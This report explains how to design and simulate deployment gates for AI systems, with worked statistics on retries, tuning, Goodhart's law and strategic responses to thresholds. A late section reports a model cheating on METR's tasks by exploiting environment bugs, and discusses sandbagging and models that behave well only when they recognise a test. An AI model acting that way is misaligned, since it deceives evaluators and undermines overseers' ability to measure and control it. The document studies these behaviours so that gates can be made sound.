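The advantage of early release also depends on whether using the cars makes them improve faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that self-driving cars do a fifth of all driving from the day of their release, and that human drivers would otherwise cause 35,000 deaths a year. The cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers now and will be 90 percent safer in ten years whether or not anyone uses them. Releasing them now saves 0.2 × 0.1 × 35,000 = 700 lives a year, or 7,000 over the decade. If experience on the road instead brings the improvement forward by five years, early release saves 35,000 lives, 28,000 of them because the cars improved sooner.

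Early release could also slow adoption. If accidents in the first decade caused a backlash that kept the cars off the road for the next five years, it would lead to 31,500 deaths that the safer cars could have prevented. That is more than the 7,000 lives early release saves without faster learning, but fewer than the 35,000 it saves with faster learning. So the finding that waiting never helps holds only for the range of assumptions in the sweep.

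A standard of "10 percent safer" is also less precise than it sounds. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that automated vehicles have no standard definition of safety, and that a vehicle may be safe only under certain conditions and with a certain level of human attention. A car could be 10 percent safer than human drivers on dry motorways but more dangerous in city traffic. Whether the car passed the gate would then depend on which roads the test covered.

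The case for releasing the cars early is strong partly because human drivers kill so many people while regulators wait. A developer applying the same reasoning to an AI system has to ask what harm continues while the gate delays its release. That harm may be large for a system that detects cancers doctors miss, but is probably small for a slightly better version of a chatbot that people can already use.

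## What happens when developers retry or tune until the gate opens?

The simulations so far have tested each candidate once. In practice, a developer whose system fails will usually change something and test again, and may run the same evaluation dozens of times before submitting anything. Both are forms of adaptation, meaning any change in candidates or scores that the gate causes. Even a developer who retests in good faith gets more chances to pass by luck.

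### Retries

An unacceptable candidate with a 5 percent chance of passing each test has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The error rate per test is still 5 percent, so an analyst who counts tests instead of candidates will not notice the problem.

The overall chance of passing is lower if part of the error carries over from one attempt to the next. If the errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 between any two attempts, ten attempts give a 25 percent chance of passing. If the errors are identical on every attempt, the chance stays at 5 percent.

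The next table uses the normal-score example again, in which quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1 and a false release is nine times as bad as a false hold. The candidate stays the same between attempts, and each attempt draws new noise.

| Rule | Threshold | False-release rate | False-hold rate | Mean cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One test | 1.81 | 1.0% | 81% | 0.45 |
| Best of three tests | 1.81 | 2.9% | 59% | 0.43 |
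| Best of ten tests | 1.81 | 9.2% | 28% | 0.55 |
| Best of ten tests, higher threshold | 2.63 | 1.0% | 66% | 0.38 |
| Average of ten tests | 0.43 | 1.0% | 33% | 0.21 |

With ten attempts at the old threshold, the gate produces a greater loss than the 0.50 from releasing nothing. Three attempts are slightly better than one because a single test holds back so many acceptable candidates that a few retries release more good systems than bad ones.

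Each attempt adds information, but keeping only the best result raises the false-release rate. Raising the threshold to 2.63 restores the original rate and still holds back fewer acceptable candidates than a single test does. Averaging all ten scores works far better still. Both methods require whoever runs the gate to know how many attempts the developer made.

### Picking the best of many versions

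Developers often test several versions of a system and submit the one with the highest score. Suppose ten versions all have a true pass rate of 90 percent, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 200 items. The best score will average about 93 percent, or about 95 percent with 100 versions. This is the same winner's curse as in Netflix's replayed experiments.

How much correction the gate needs depends on how much the versions differ in quality. If their true qualities are independent, as in the normal-score example, a candidate that scores 1.81 has a 10 percent chance of being unacceptable no matter how many others the developer tested. The other scores provide no information about this candidate's quality, and the threshold already accounts for luck in its score. But ten wordings of the same prompt probably have almost the same quality, so picking the best of them is much like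 testing one candidate ten times. The third row of the table is the better guide in that case.

Schultzberg points out that if teams stop as soon as a score clears the threshold, their releases will cluster just above it, where the risk is highest. In his customer-support example, the risk is 10 percent at the threshold but averages 4.9 percent among shipped changes, so clustering could roughly double the share of unacceptable releases without exceeding the limit.

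Discarding failed attempts can also push the risk above the limit. In the normal-score example, 11 percent of the systems released after up to ten attempts at a threshold of 1.81 are unacceptable, although the gate was supposed to keep the risk of each release at or below 10 percent.

### Tuning on the same items

Tuning can accumulate many lucky changes, rather than just selecting one lucky version. Suppose a developer considers 25 small changes to a prompt, none of which affects true quality. On a fixed set of test items, each change raises or lowers the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

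If the developer adopts only the best change, the score rises by about 1 point. If the developer keeps every change that raised the score and the effects add up, the expected gain is

25 × 0.5/√(2π) = 5 points.

The gain would disappear on new items. Like most people improving a prompt, the developer kept the edits that helped. The final score is misleading because the developer used the same items to choose the edits and to grade the result.

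### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now use the name Goodhart's law for many situations in which a measure stops working once someone optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, using a model that closely resembles a deployment gate. In the model, a regulator cannot observe the true goal, so it permits whatever scores above a threshold on a proxy.

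Selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart, happens whenever the proxy is imperfect. High scorers tend to have both high quality and noise in their favor, so their quality is lower than their scores suggest. Their expected quality is still above average and keeps rising with the threshold.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. A developer who learned the relation from moderate scores may get no warning before candidates reach that region. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of goal-directed agents, says that Bayesian statistics can correct for selection on noise, but that a sudden change in behaviour is harder to anticipate.

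In the causal variant, an intervention changes the relation. For example, training pupils in test-taking makes their scores on one exam a poorer guide to their scores on another. Tuning an AI system to a benchmark's format could have a similar effect. The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals, and belongs with strategic responses to the gate.

An earlier example can show how differently the first two mechanisms behave. In that example, 1 percent of tests malfunctioned, and the noise in those tests had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1. Suppose a developer tests many versions of independent quality and picks the highest scorer.

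| Versions tested | Average true quality of the winner, no malfunctions | Average true quality of the winner, 1% malfunctions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.65 |

Testing more versions always finds a better one when the test has only ordinary noise. But if the test occasionally malfunctions, a search through 1,000 versions usually picks one whose test malfunctioned, and the winner is worse than the winner of a search through ten.

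El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. Long tails favour the strong law. An analyst who simulates repeated retries or tuning therefore has to take more care with rare, large errors than one who simulates single tests.

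Raising the threshold can compensate for noise, but not always for a breakdown in the relation between test gains and outcomes for users. Schultzberg simulated a support agent whose outcome for users improved with the true test gain up to 2 points, then got worse by 0.08 points for each further point. Before the relation changed in this way, about 6 percent of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome. Afterwards 31 percent did, against a limit of 10 percent. No stricter threshold could have brought the rate back within the limit, because even changes with the most favourable test result had a 21 percent risk of failing to improve the outcome.

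### Two agents that revised themselves

Two experiments in 2026 ran an automated loop in which software proposed changes to an agent and a gate accepted or rejected each one. Their results seem to contradict each other.

In *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent*, Wang (2026) studied an agent that shops in WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent had a library of small plugins, each with settings such as a price limit. In each round, a language model proposed edits to the library, and the gate kept them if the agent's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose at all on 20 held-out shopping tasks. The average gain at the gate, pooled over six runs, was 0.0064, but on 60 fresh tasks the final libraries scored 0.0486 lower than before.

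Wang interprets the opposite signs as an early symptom of Goodhart's law and argues that noise could not have produced them. But these tests were very noisy. Before any edits, the same library's scores on the training and validation tasks differed by 0.10 on average, about 16 times the reported gain.

Even the number of accepted edits looks much like luck. If no edit had any effect and each of the ten rounds drew a new random score, the gate would still accept about two edits per run, because a later score sometimes beats all the earlier ones. Over six runs that makes about 12, with a standard deviation of about 3, and the gate accepted 17 in the main set of six runs. The accepted gains in those runs average about 0.04, so it is unclear which runs the pooled +0.0064 covers, and Wang gives no intervals for either pooled figure. The experiment is reasonable evidence that gains at the gate did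 not carry over to new tasks, but weak evidence that the edits made the agent worse.

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated a system that screens alerts about a lender's customers. Partway through each run, a regulator reinterpreted the rules, and the system began flagging many customers it should have cleared. A loop then searched for a change that would fix this. Akhtyamov ran the loop 90 times with a gate and 90 times with a simpler check.

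| | With the gate | With the simpler check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that raised the true error | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of true alerts missed | 0 | 49 |

The simpler check accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in the latest 500 cases. Reviewers examined every flagged customer but only 5 percent of the cleared ones, so most missed alerts went unseen. A change that flagged fewer customers therefore looked like an improvement. In one group of runs, the final system wrongly flagged no more customers than the ideal one did, but missed 80 percent of true alerts on average. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the score left out most missed alerts.

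The gate used about 8,050 past cases, relabelled under the new rule, which made it possible to measure both kinds of error. To pass, a change had to reduce the targeted error, with the lower end of a 95 percent interval for the reduction above zero, and make no more than 0.5 percent of previously correct decisions wrong. One proposed change would have cut false alarms by 6.2 percentage points, with an interval from 5.5 to 6.9. The gate rejected it because it would also have reversed 12.9 percent of previously correct decisions.

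These choices largely explain the contrast with Wang's experiment. Wang's gate accepted any improvement on 20 tasks, where luck could easily outweigh a real effect. Akhtyamov's gate compared versions on hundreds of times as many cases and ignored small differences. Retrying also helped the loop little, because the simulated agent made the same random errors whichever version was running. Resubmitting an unchanged proposal against the same system would have produced the same verdict, whereas with a language model the second attempt might have passed by luck.

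The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov checked the admitted changes on other past cases from the same period, labelled by the same rule, and calls the test "weak by construction" because a change that passes on one half of such data will almost always pass on the other. The experiment used no language model, and the loop chose from a short list of edits that included the right one. Even if the 144 admissions were independent, zero errors would be consistent with up to 2 percent of admitted changes being unacceptable.

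The gate also wrongly rejected the right change 25 times, nearly all in the hardest setting, where half the runs never recovered. Doubling the 0.5 percent tolerance let every run in that setting recover and admitted no harmful changes. A version of the gate that kept the old labels rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the right one 470 times, because every correct repair counted as a mistake under the old rule.

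### Adding adaptation to a simulation

To include retries and tuning, the analyst simulates projects instead of isolated candidates.

1. **Draw the starting quality and the effect of revisions.** Some revisions fix real faults, others do nothing, and a few make the system worse.
2. **Divide the error into parts.** A judge's bias may persist through the whole project. Errors tied to particular test items last as long as the developer reuses those items. The rest is new on every run.
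3. **Give the developer a policy.** For example, the developer might stop at the first pass, give up after ten failures, or keep every edit that raises the score.
4. **Let the gate remember.** Record the number of attempts, any change in the threshold and the scores the developer has seen.
5. **Count errors by project.** Check whether the released version was acceptable. If the developer gave up, check whether any version the gate held was acceptable.

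After a hold, a developer may repair a real fault before retrying. A simulation in which quality never changes therefore makes retries look worse than they are, and one in which every revision helps makes them look better than they are. To choose realistic settings, a developer can log attempts and retest some finished versions on new items. The average drop in score estimates how much of the apparent progress came from luck or from tuning to the original items.

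### What the remedies cost

Using fresh test items for each attempt removes the gains from tuning to particular items, but a developer can still retry until the system passes by chance. Fresh items may even make retries more effective, since an unchanged system is tested on different items each time.

Retries also use up test items. Suppose the standard is a 90 percent pass rate, the developer has 2,000 items, and a system exactly at the standard has a 5 percent chance of passing each test. If the developer uses all the items in one test, a system needs to score about 91.1 percent to pass. If the developer splits them into ten separate tests of 200, the passing score rises to about 93.5 percent, and many systems slightly better than the standard will fail any given attempt.

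**A limit on attempts** takes no effort to administer, but it can hold back good systems along with bad ones. In the earlier table, limiting developers to three attempts instead of ten cuts the false-release rate from 9.2 to 2.9 percent but raises the false-hold rate from 28 to 59 percent. A limit also blocks a developer who fixes the real fault just after the last permitted attempt.

**Stricter thresholds for later attempts** allow any number of retries. Suppose a system exactly at the standard may have at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing. The gate can allow a 2.5 percent chance on the first attempt, 1.25 percent on the second, and so on, halving each time, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. The next table shows results for an acceptable candidate whose true quality is two standard errors above the standard, with independent noise on each attempt.

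| Attempt | Margin required, in standard errors | Chance that the candidate is still held |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only one allowed | 1.64 | 36% |
| First of many | 1.96 | 48% |
| Second | 2.24 | 29% |
| Third | 2.50 | 20% |

The candidate is more likely to fail at first, but by the second attempt it has done better than under the single-test rule. The limit holds when errors are correlated, but not when developers tune on the same items, so this remedy still needs new items. Cho and Sun's method serves the same purpose, but accumulates evidence over attempts instead of discarding the earlier scores.

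**The Ladder** limits what a developer can learn from each test. Blum and Hardt (2015) designed it for machine learning competitions, in which teams repeatedly submit predictions for the same hidden answers. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often teams could submit and rounded the scores. It also reserved part of the test set for a final ranking, which protected the final result but not the public scores shown during the competition.

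The Ladder compares each submission with the team's best reported score. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the reported score can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions the team makes. The team therefore learns little about the hidden answers that it could use for tuning.

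In the example of 25 prompt changes, a margin of 2 points would hide almost every lucky gain, since each change typically moves the score by only half a point, but it would also hide a real gain of half a point. If a deployment gate worked this way, a developer would have to combine several small improvements before submitting them, and rejecting a real improvement because it was smaller than the margin would be a false hold.

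Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, whereas the error of Kaggle's method can grow with the square root of that number. Even so, their formula requires about 34,000 test items for 95 percent confidence that the reported best score is within 10 percentage points of the truth after 100 submissions. If all 100 submissions were fixed before anyone saw a score, a standard bound would require about 415 items for the same accuracy and confidence.

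These are worst-case figures, and the Ladder did much better in their experiments. When they simulated a deliberate attempt to inflate the score, the Ladder's estimates were only slightly biased, while the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly. The two leaderboards did not differ significantly on real submissions from a Kaggle competition with little overfitting.

Both the Ladder and attempt limits depend on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs is roughly proportional to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items. A company with several teams working on similar systems could accidentally create the same problem if the gate counted each team's attempts separately. Neither remedy restricts a developer who has a private copy of the test, because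 attempts on that copy never reach the gate.

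## What happens when a system or its developer responds to the rule itself?

A developer who knows the threshold can go beyond retries and tuning and look for the easiest way to reach it. To simulate this, an analyst has to announce the rule first, then let each developer or system choose its best response (the action that benefits it most under that rule), and only then count errors.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this sequence as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates. Contestant sees the rule and may alter a candidate's measured features, but loses points for doing so. Jury scores a point if its decision is right for the candidate as it was before any alteration. In one example, the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number for admissions,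 parents could fill an attic with unread books.

### Inflating a score

In the game, acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. Contestant will therefore give up any amount below 2 to pass.

Suppose that a test has no noise, that true quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that candidates with quality above 0 are acceptable. A developer can raise a score by *g* without improving the system, at a cost of *g*²/2. This is worthwhile as long as

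*g*²/2 < 2, or *g* < 2.

With a threshold of 0, every candidate with quality above −2 now passes, including 95 percent of the unacceptable ones. If all developers can inflate their scores equally, raising the threshold to 2 restores the original decisions, because it is worth inflating a score enough to reach 2 only for candidates with quality above 0.

The correct decisions now require most acceptable candidates to inflate their scores too. This lowers acceptable candidates' payoffs by an average of 0.90, nearly half of what passing is worth. Jury's payoff does not include this loss. The scores also become less informative, since 95 percent of the released candidates score exactly 2.

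If only half the developers can inflate their scores, no threshold restores the original decisions. In the table, a false release still counts as nine times as bad as a false hold.

| Threshold | False-release rate | False-hold rate | Mean cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 48% | 0% | 2.15 |
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0% | 48% | 0.24 |

A threshold of 0 releases unacceptable candidates with inflated scores, while a threshold of 2 holds 95 percent of the acceptable candidates whose developers did not or could not inflate scores. A threshold of 1 produces errors on 34 percent of all candidates, compared with 24 percent at either 0 or 2. Under these error weights, the best threshold is 0 until more than one developer in ten can inflate scores, and 2 after that.

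Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret is unreliable, because it may leak and outsiders can often infer it from past decisions. A developer who is allowed many attempts can infer a secret threshold especially easily.

The correction also depends on knowing how much a system or its developer loses by inflating a score. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing their messages. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when the estimate was wrong and there was little gaming. This is encouraging, but spam filters handle far more cases than a gate for AI systems does.

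### When effort improves the system

A developer may also respond to a gate by fixing the system. Hardt and colleagues judge decisions by the candidate's original features, so releasing a repaired system would count as an error in their model. If developers can change a candidate's true quality, the analyst has to recalculate which candidates are acceptable after those changes.

Suppose every developer in the example can still inflate the score as before, but can also raise true quality by *e* at a cost of *e*², twice the cost of inflating the score by the same amount. The cheapest way to gain points is then to get two-thirds from inflation and one-third from real improvement. Gaining *d* points this way costs *d*²/3, so developers will make up a shortfall of at most √6 ≈ 2.45 points.

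| Threshold | Acceptable and released | Unacceptable and released | Held |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | 69% | 23% | 7% |
| 1.63 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| 3 | 29% | 0% | 71% |

Half of the candidates were acceptable at the start. A threshold of 1.63 leads enough developers to improve their systems that the gate releases 79 percent of candidates, all of them acceptable. But a gate can be too strict to motivate developers whose systems are far from passing. At a threshold of 3, many developers give up, and the gate holds 42 percent of the candidates that were acceptable at the start.

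The mix of inflation and improvement depends on the relative burden of each, which inspections can change. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs one more point. Earning a credential would lower the applicant's payoff by 0.6, while falsely reporting more assets would lower it by 0.2. Being caught is 2 units worse than being accepted. If the lender detects 5 percent of false reports, the expected loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40 percent, the expected loss is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

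The applicant stops faking at a detection rate of 20 percent. Inspecting more often would deter no further faking by this applicant and would lead to more false accusations against honest ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that total welfare is highest when inspections are just frequent enough to deter faking. Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, so rare inspections with heavy penalties can deter as well as frequent ones with light penalties. A company that bears none of the harm from false accusations will prefer heavy penalties and few inspections, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer the reverse. These results assume that applicants know the detection rate and the penalty in advance.

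### Who applies

The base rate can also depend on the gate, because developers decide whether to submit a candidate. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a regulator who doesn't know whether a drug works and a company that does. In its example, a trial costs the company $10 million and leads to approval for 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones.

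| Profit if approved | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Expected result for its maker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | +$40 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million |

In the first row, companies with ineffective drugs don't apply, so every approved drug works. In the second row they do apply, and if there are 20 ineffective drugs for each effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs are ineffective, even though the test is the same. The stricter test in the third row deters those companies again.

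In general, a gate deters developers who know that their candidate is unacceptable if

false-release rate × value of release ≤ cost of applying.

A regulator can therefore raise the cost of applying instead of tightening the test. If approval brings a profit of $1 billion and the false-release rate is 5 percent, a total cost of $50 million removes the expected gain from an ineffective drug. The maker of an effective drug would still expect to gain $750 million, but a small company might not be able to raise the $50 million.

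Another option is to make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues use e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the drug is ineffective. If the permitted profit is the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, a company with an ineffective drug can at best expect to break even. The regulator does not need to know how many such companies exist.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to trials that the company may stop whenever it likes. As in Cho and Sun's rule for repeated attempts, the evidence for an ineffective product has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching level *a*. A company that pays $10 million to enter could receive $100 million when the evidence reaches 20 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. If the product is ineffective, the expected value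 of the first payment is at most $100 million/20 = $5 million and that of the second is at most $500 million/100 = $5 million, so together they are worth no more than the company paid to enter. Chugg and colleagues suggest that a drug regulator could grant limited approval on early evidence and widen it later.

Other work examines choices that this simple rule leaves out. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models how the significance threshold affects whether companies apply and how large a trial they run. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) studies applicants who care about risk as well as average profit. Bates and colleagues show that their contracts still deter cautious companies with ineffective products, but may also deter some cautious companies with effective products.

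For AI systems, the weakest assumption is that applicants know the quality of their own systems. A developer who believes that an unsafe system is safe will apply anyway. Testing may also be cheap compared with the value of release. If an evaluation costs $1 million and release is worth $1 billion, deterrence requires a false-release rate of at most 0.1 percent. A developer would need about 3,000 candidates known to be unacceptable to certify a rate that low by the method described earlier.

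### Who gets access first

After a release, other people respond as well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory whose new system can help attackers and defenders find software flaws. The laboratory can release the system to everyone, give defenders early access, or withhold it from both sides. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch the same flaws, using whichever systems they have.

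Each round of the game lasts a week, and each side attempts one step per round. An attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch. If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With the study's estimates for two Anthropic models, the steps for a single flaw add up to the following times.

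| Model used by defender | Model used by attacker | Weeks to ship a patch | Weeks to build an exploit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

Giving the newer model to both sides speeds up the attacker more than the defender. Defenders are faster on average only if they get it first, and even then users take about nine more weeks to install the patch. In the full game with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders a 24-week head start, which reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under public release.

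The finding that early access for defenders is the best choice is more reliable than the number of weeks. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates within their uncertainty, it held in 80 to 95 percent of simulations for each of four model transitions. But the best head start for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. The best length also depends on the cost of delay, which the researchers chose themselves because no public data were available. The success rates came from five experts simulated by GPT-5.1. The researchers also assumed that defenders can see the attacker's progress, that attackers want only to cause damage, and that no attacker obtains the new system early.

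Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release. This shows that defenders can use a head start, but it doesn't show how long the head start should last.

The model concerns the timing of access and does not set a score threshold. Based on it, a gate simulation could include limited release as a possible decision and let the harm from a false release depend on who receives the system first.

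### Systems that respond to the test

The candidate itself may also respond to an evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

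| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a gate required extra safeguards for any model with an estimated time horizon above 50 hours. If cheating counted as failure, the model would not need them, because even the upper end of its interval would be below the threshold. It would need them under either of the other treatments. If a company instead required a long time horizon as evidence of usefulness, counting cheating as failure would make the model fail a gate it would otherwise pass.

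METR normally counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this scoring put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so this scoring can understate its ability, while counting the attempt as a success can overstate it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

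METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and long-term trends that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. To handle this kind of disagreement, a gate could calculate the decision under each treatment and refer the candidate if the decisions differ.

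Cheating makes a high score harder to interpret, and evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognize that it is being tested, can do the same for good behaviour. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This does not show that the model behaved better because it was being tested. METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

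A system might also do badly on a test on purpose, to avoid the restrictions that a high score would trigger. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a taxonomy of such behaviour, calls this capability sandbagging. One sign is that the system does consistently worse on capability tests than on real tasks.

To include evaluation awareness in a simulation, an analyst can give each candidate a probability *d* of recognizing a test. If the candidate behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes one and otherwise breaks a rule at its true rate *v*, the test will measure a rate of

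(1 − *d*) × *v*.

A system that breaks a rule in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 90 percent of tests and follows the rule in those, will appear to break it in only 0.1 percent. If every candidate recognized 90 percent of tests, the developer could compensate by making the limit ten times as strict. If only some did, the developer would face the same problem as with unequal inflation.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses a simple game to show why a test should look like real use. An evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned system and decides whether to deploy a second. A system that can tell the two situations apart can comply in the test and misbehave after deployment every time. One that cannot has to comply with the same probability *p* in both, so its chance of passing and then misbehaving is *p*(1 − *p*), at most 25 percent. If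 it has to pass ten such tests, the chance falls to at most 3.5 percent.

These limits apply to a system that acts only once after deployment. If a system acts 1,000 times and a single violation is enough to cause the harm, one that rarely misbehaves has up to a 95 percent chance of passing all ten tests and then causing the harm. Even realistic tests, such as those in OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, would therefore give little protection against such a system.

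### The response loop

Candidates may change again each time the developer revises the rule. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that can change the reality they describe, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). For example, if an app predicts that a route will be the fastest, drivers may follow the prediction and congest the route. Perdomo and colleagues call a rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the population that results from using it.

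Strategic classification derives each response from the candidate's costs and benefits. Performative prediction instead assumes that the population changes smoothly with the rule, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains. An analyst can use either approach in the same loop:

1. **Set a rule.** Begin with the threshold that works best if nobody responds.
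2. **Compute the responses.** Let developers decide whether to apply, improve the system, inflate the score or give up. Let systems that recognize tests change their behaviour.
3. **Recount the errors.** Recalculate true quality where it has changed, generate new scores and apply the rule.
4. **Revise and repeat.** Choose the best threshold for the new scores, and continue until the threshold stops changing or clearly will not settle.

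In the normal-score example with a noise standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for passive candidates is 1.81. Suppose developers inflate every score by half of whatever threshold the gate uses.

| Round | Threshold | Inflation in response | False-release rate | False-hold rate | Mean cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 6.8% | 55% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 2.8% | 69% | 0.47 |
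| 3 | 3.17 | 1.59 | 1.7% | 75% | 0.45 |
| Limit | 3.62 | 1.81 | 1.0% | 81% | 0.45 |

In the first round, the gate's loss exceeds 0.50, the loss from releasing nothing. The threshold then approaches a stable value of 3.62, where the error rates return to their original levels. If developers instead inflated scores by the full threshold, each round would raise both the scores and the threshold by another 1.81, so neither would stabilize.

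The loop can settle on a rule that isn't the best one, because each revision treats the latest scores as fixed and may miss a threshold that would have led developers to improve their systems. With a single threshold, the analyst can compute the response to every plausible value and compare the results, but this becomes impractical for complicated rules with many features. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule against strategic candidates, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

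Responses to the rule can also change which test is best. Suppose that some developers can add 2 points to their score on the accurate test from earlier (noise standard deviation 0.5), but nobody can inflate their score on the noisier test (standard deviation 1). The table gives the mean cost per candidate.

| Gate | Nobody inflates | One in ten inflates | Everyone inflates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
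| Accurate test, original threshold of 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 3.37 |
| Accurate test, best threshold for each case | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Noisier test, threshold of 1.81 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The accurate test is clearly better when candidates do not respond to the rule. If one developer in ten can inflate its score, the noisier test is better, even after the analyst adjusts the accurate test's threshold. If every developer can inflate its score, the accurate test is better again, because a higher threshold cancels the inflation. In this example, the noisier test is better when between about 5 and 22 percent of developers can inflate their scores.

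A developer would rarely know that percentage well enough to make the choice. When scores rise after a threshold becomes public, the cause could be real improvement, inflation or both, and no one can tell which from the scores alone. The response may also change over time. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that groups learn about a rule and adapt at different rates, so the population can keep shifting even if the rule stays the same. An early measurement might find that 3 percent of developers inflate their scores, which favours the accurate test, while others are still learning how to.

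## How can a gate be checked once it is in use?

A threshold that works for the first developers who face it may fail once others learn to inflate their scores, so a gate needs checking for as long as it is in use. This is difficult because the gate limits which outcomes can be observed. Candidates that are held back never reach real users, and a team that releases the rest on scores alone, to avoid running an experiment, may never measure their outcomes carefully.

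### Outcomes that the gate hides

Courts face the same problem with bail. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past decisions determine which outcomes are available for judging those decisions.

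The problem is worse when the decisions were based on information that nobody recorded. Suppose 100 candidates have the same score and 30 are unacceptable. A reviewer reads their transcripts, keeps no notes, and holds 40 of the candidates.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 55 | 5 | 8% |
| Held | 15 | 25 | 63% |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 30% |

The developer's log contains the scores, the decisions and the outcomes of the 60 releases, so the risk estimated from it for candidates with this score is 8 percent. If the developer then replaces the reviewer with a rule that releases every candidate with this score, 30 percent of the releases will be unacceptable. A longer log would not correct this underestimate.

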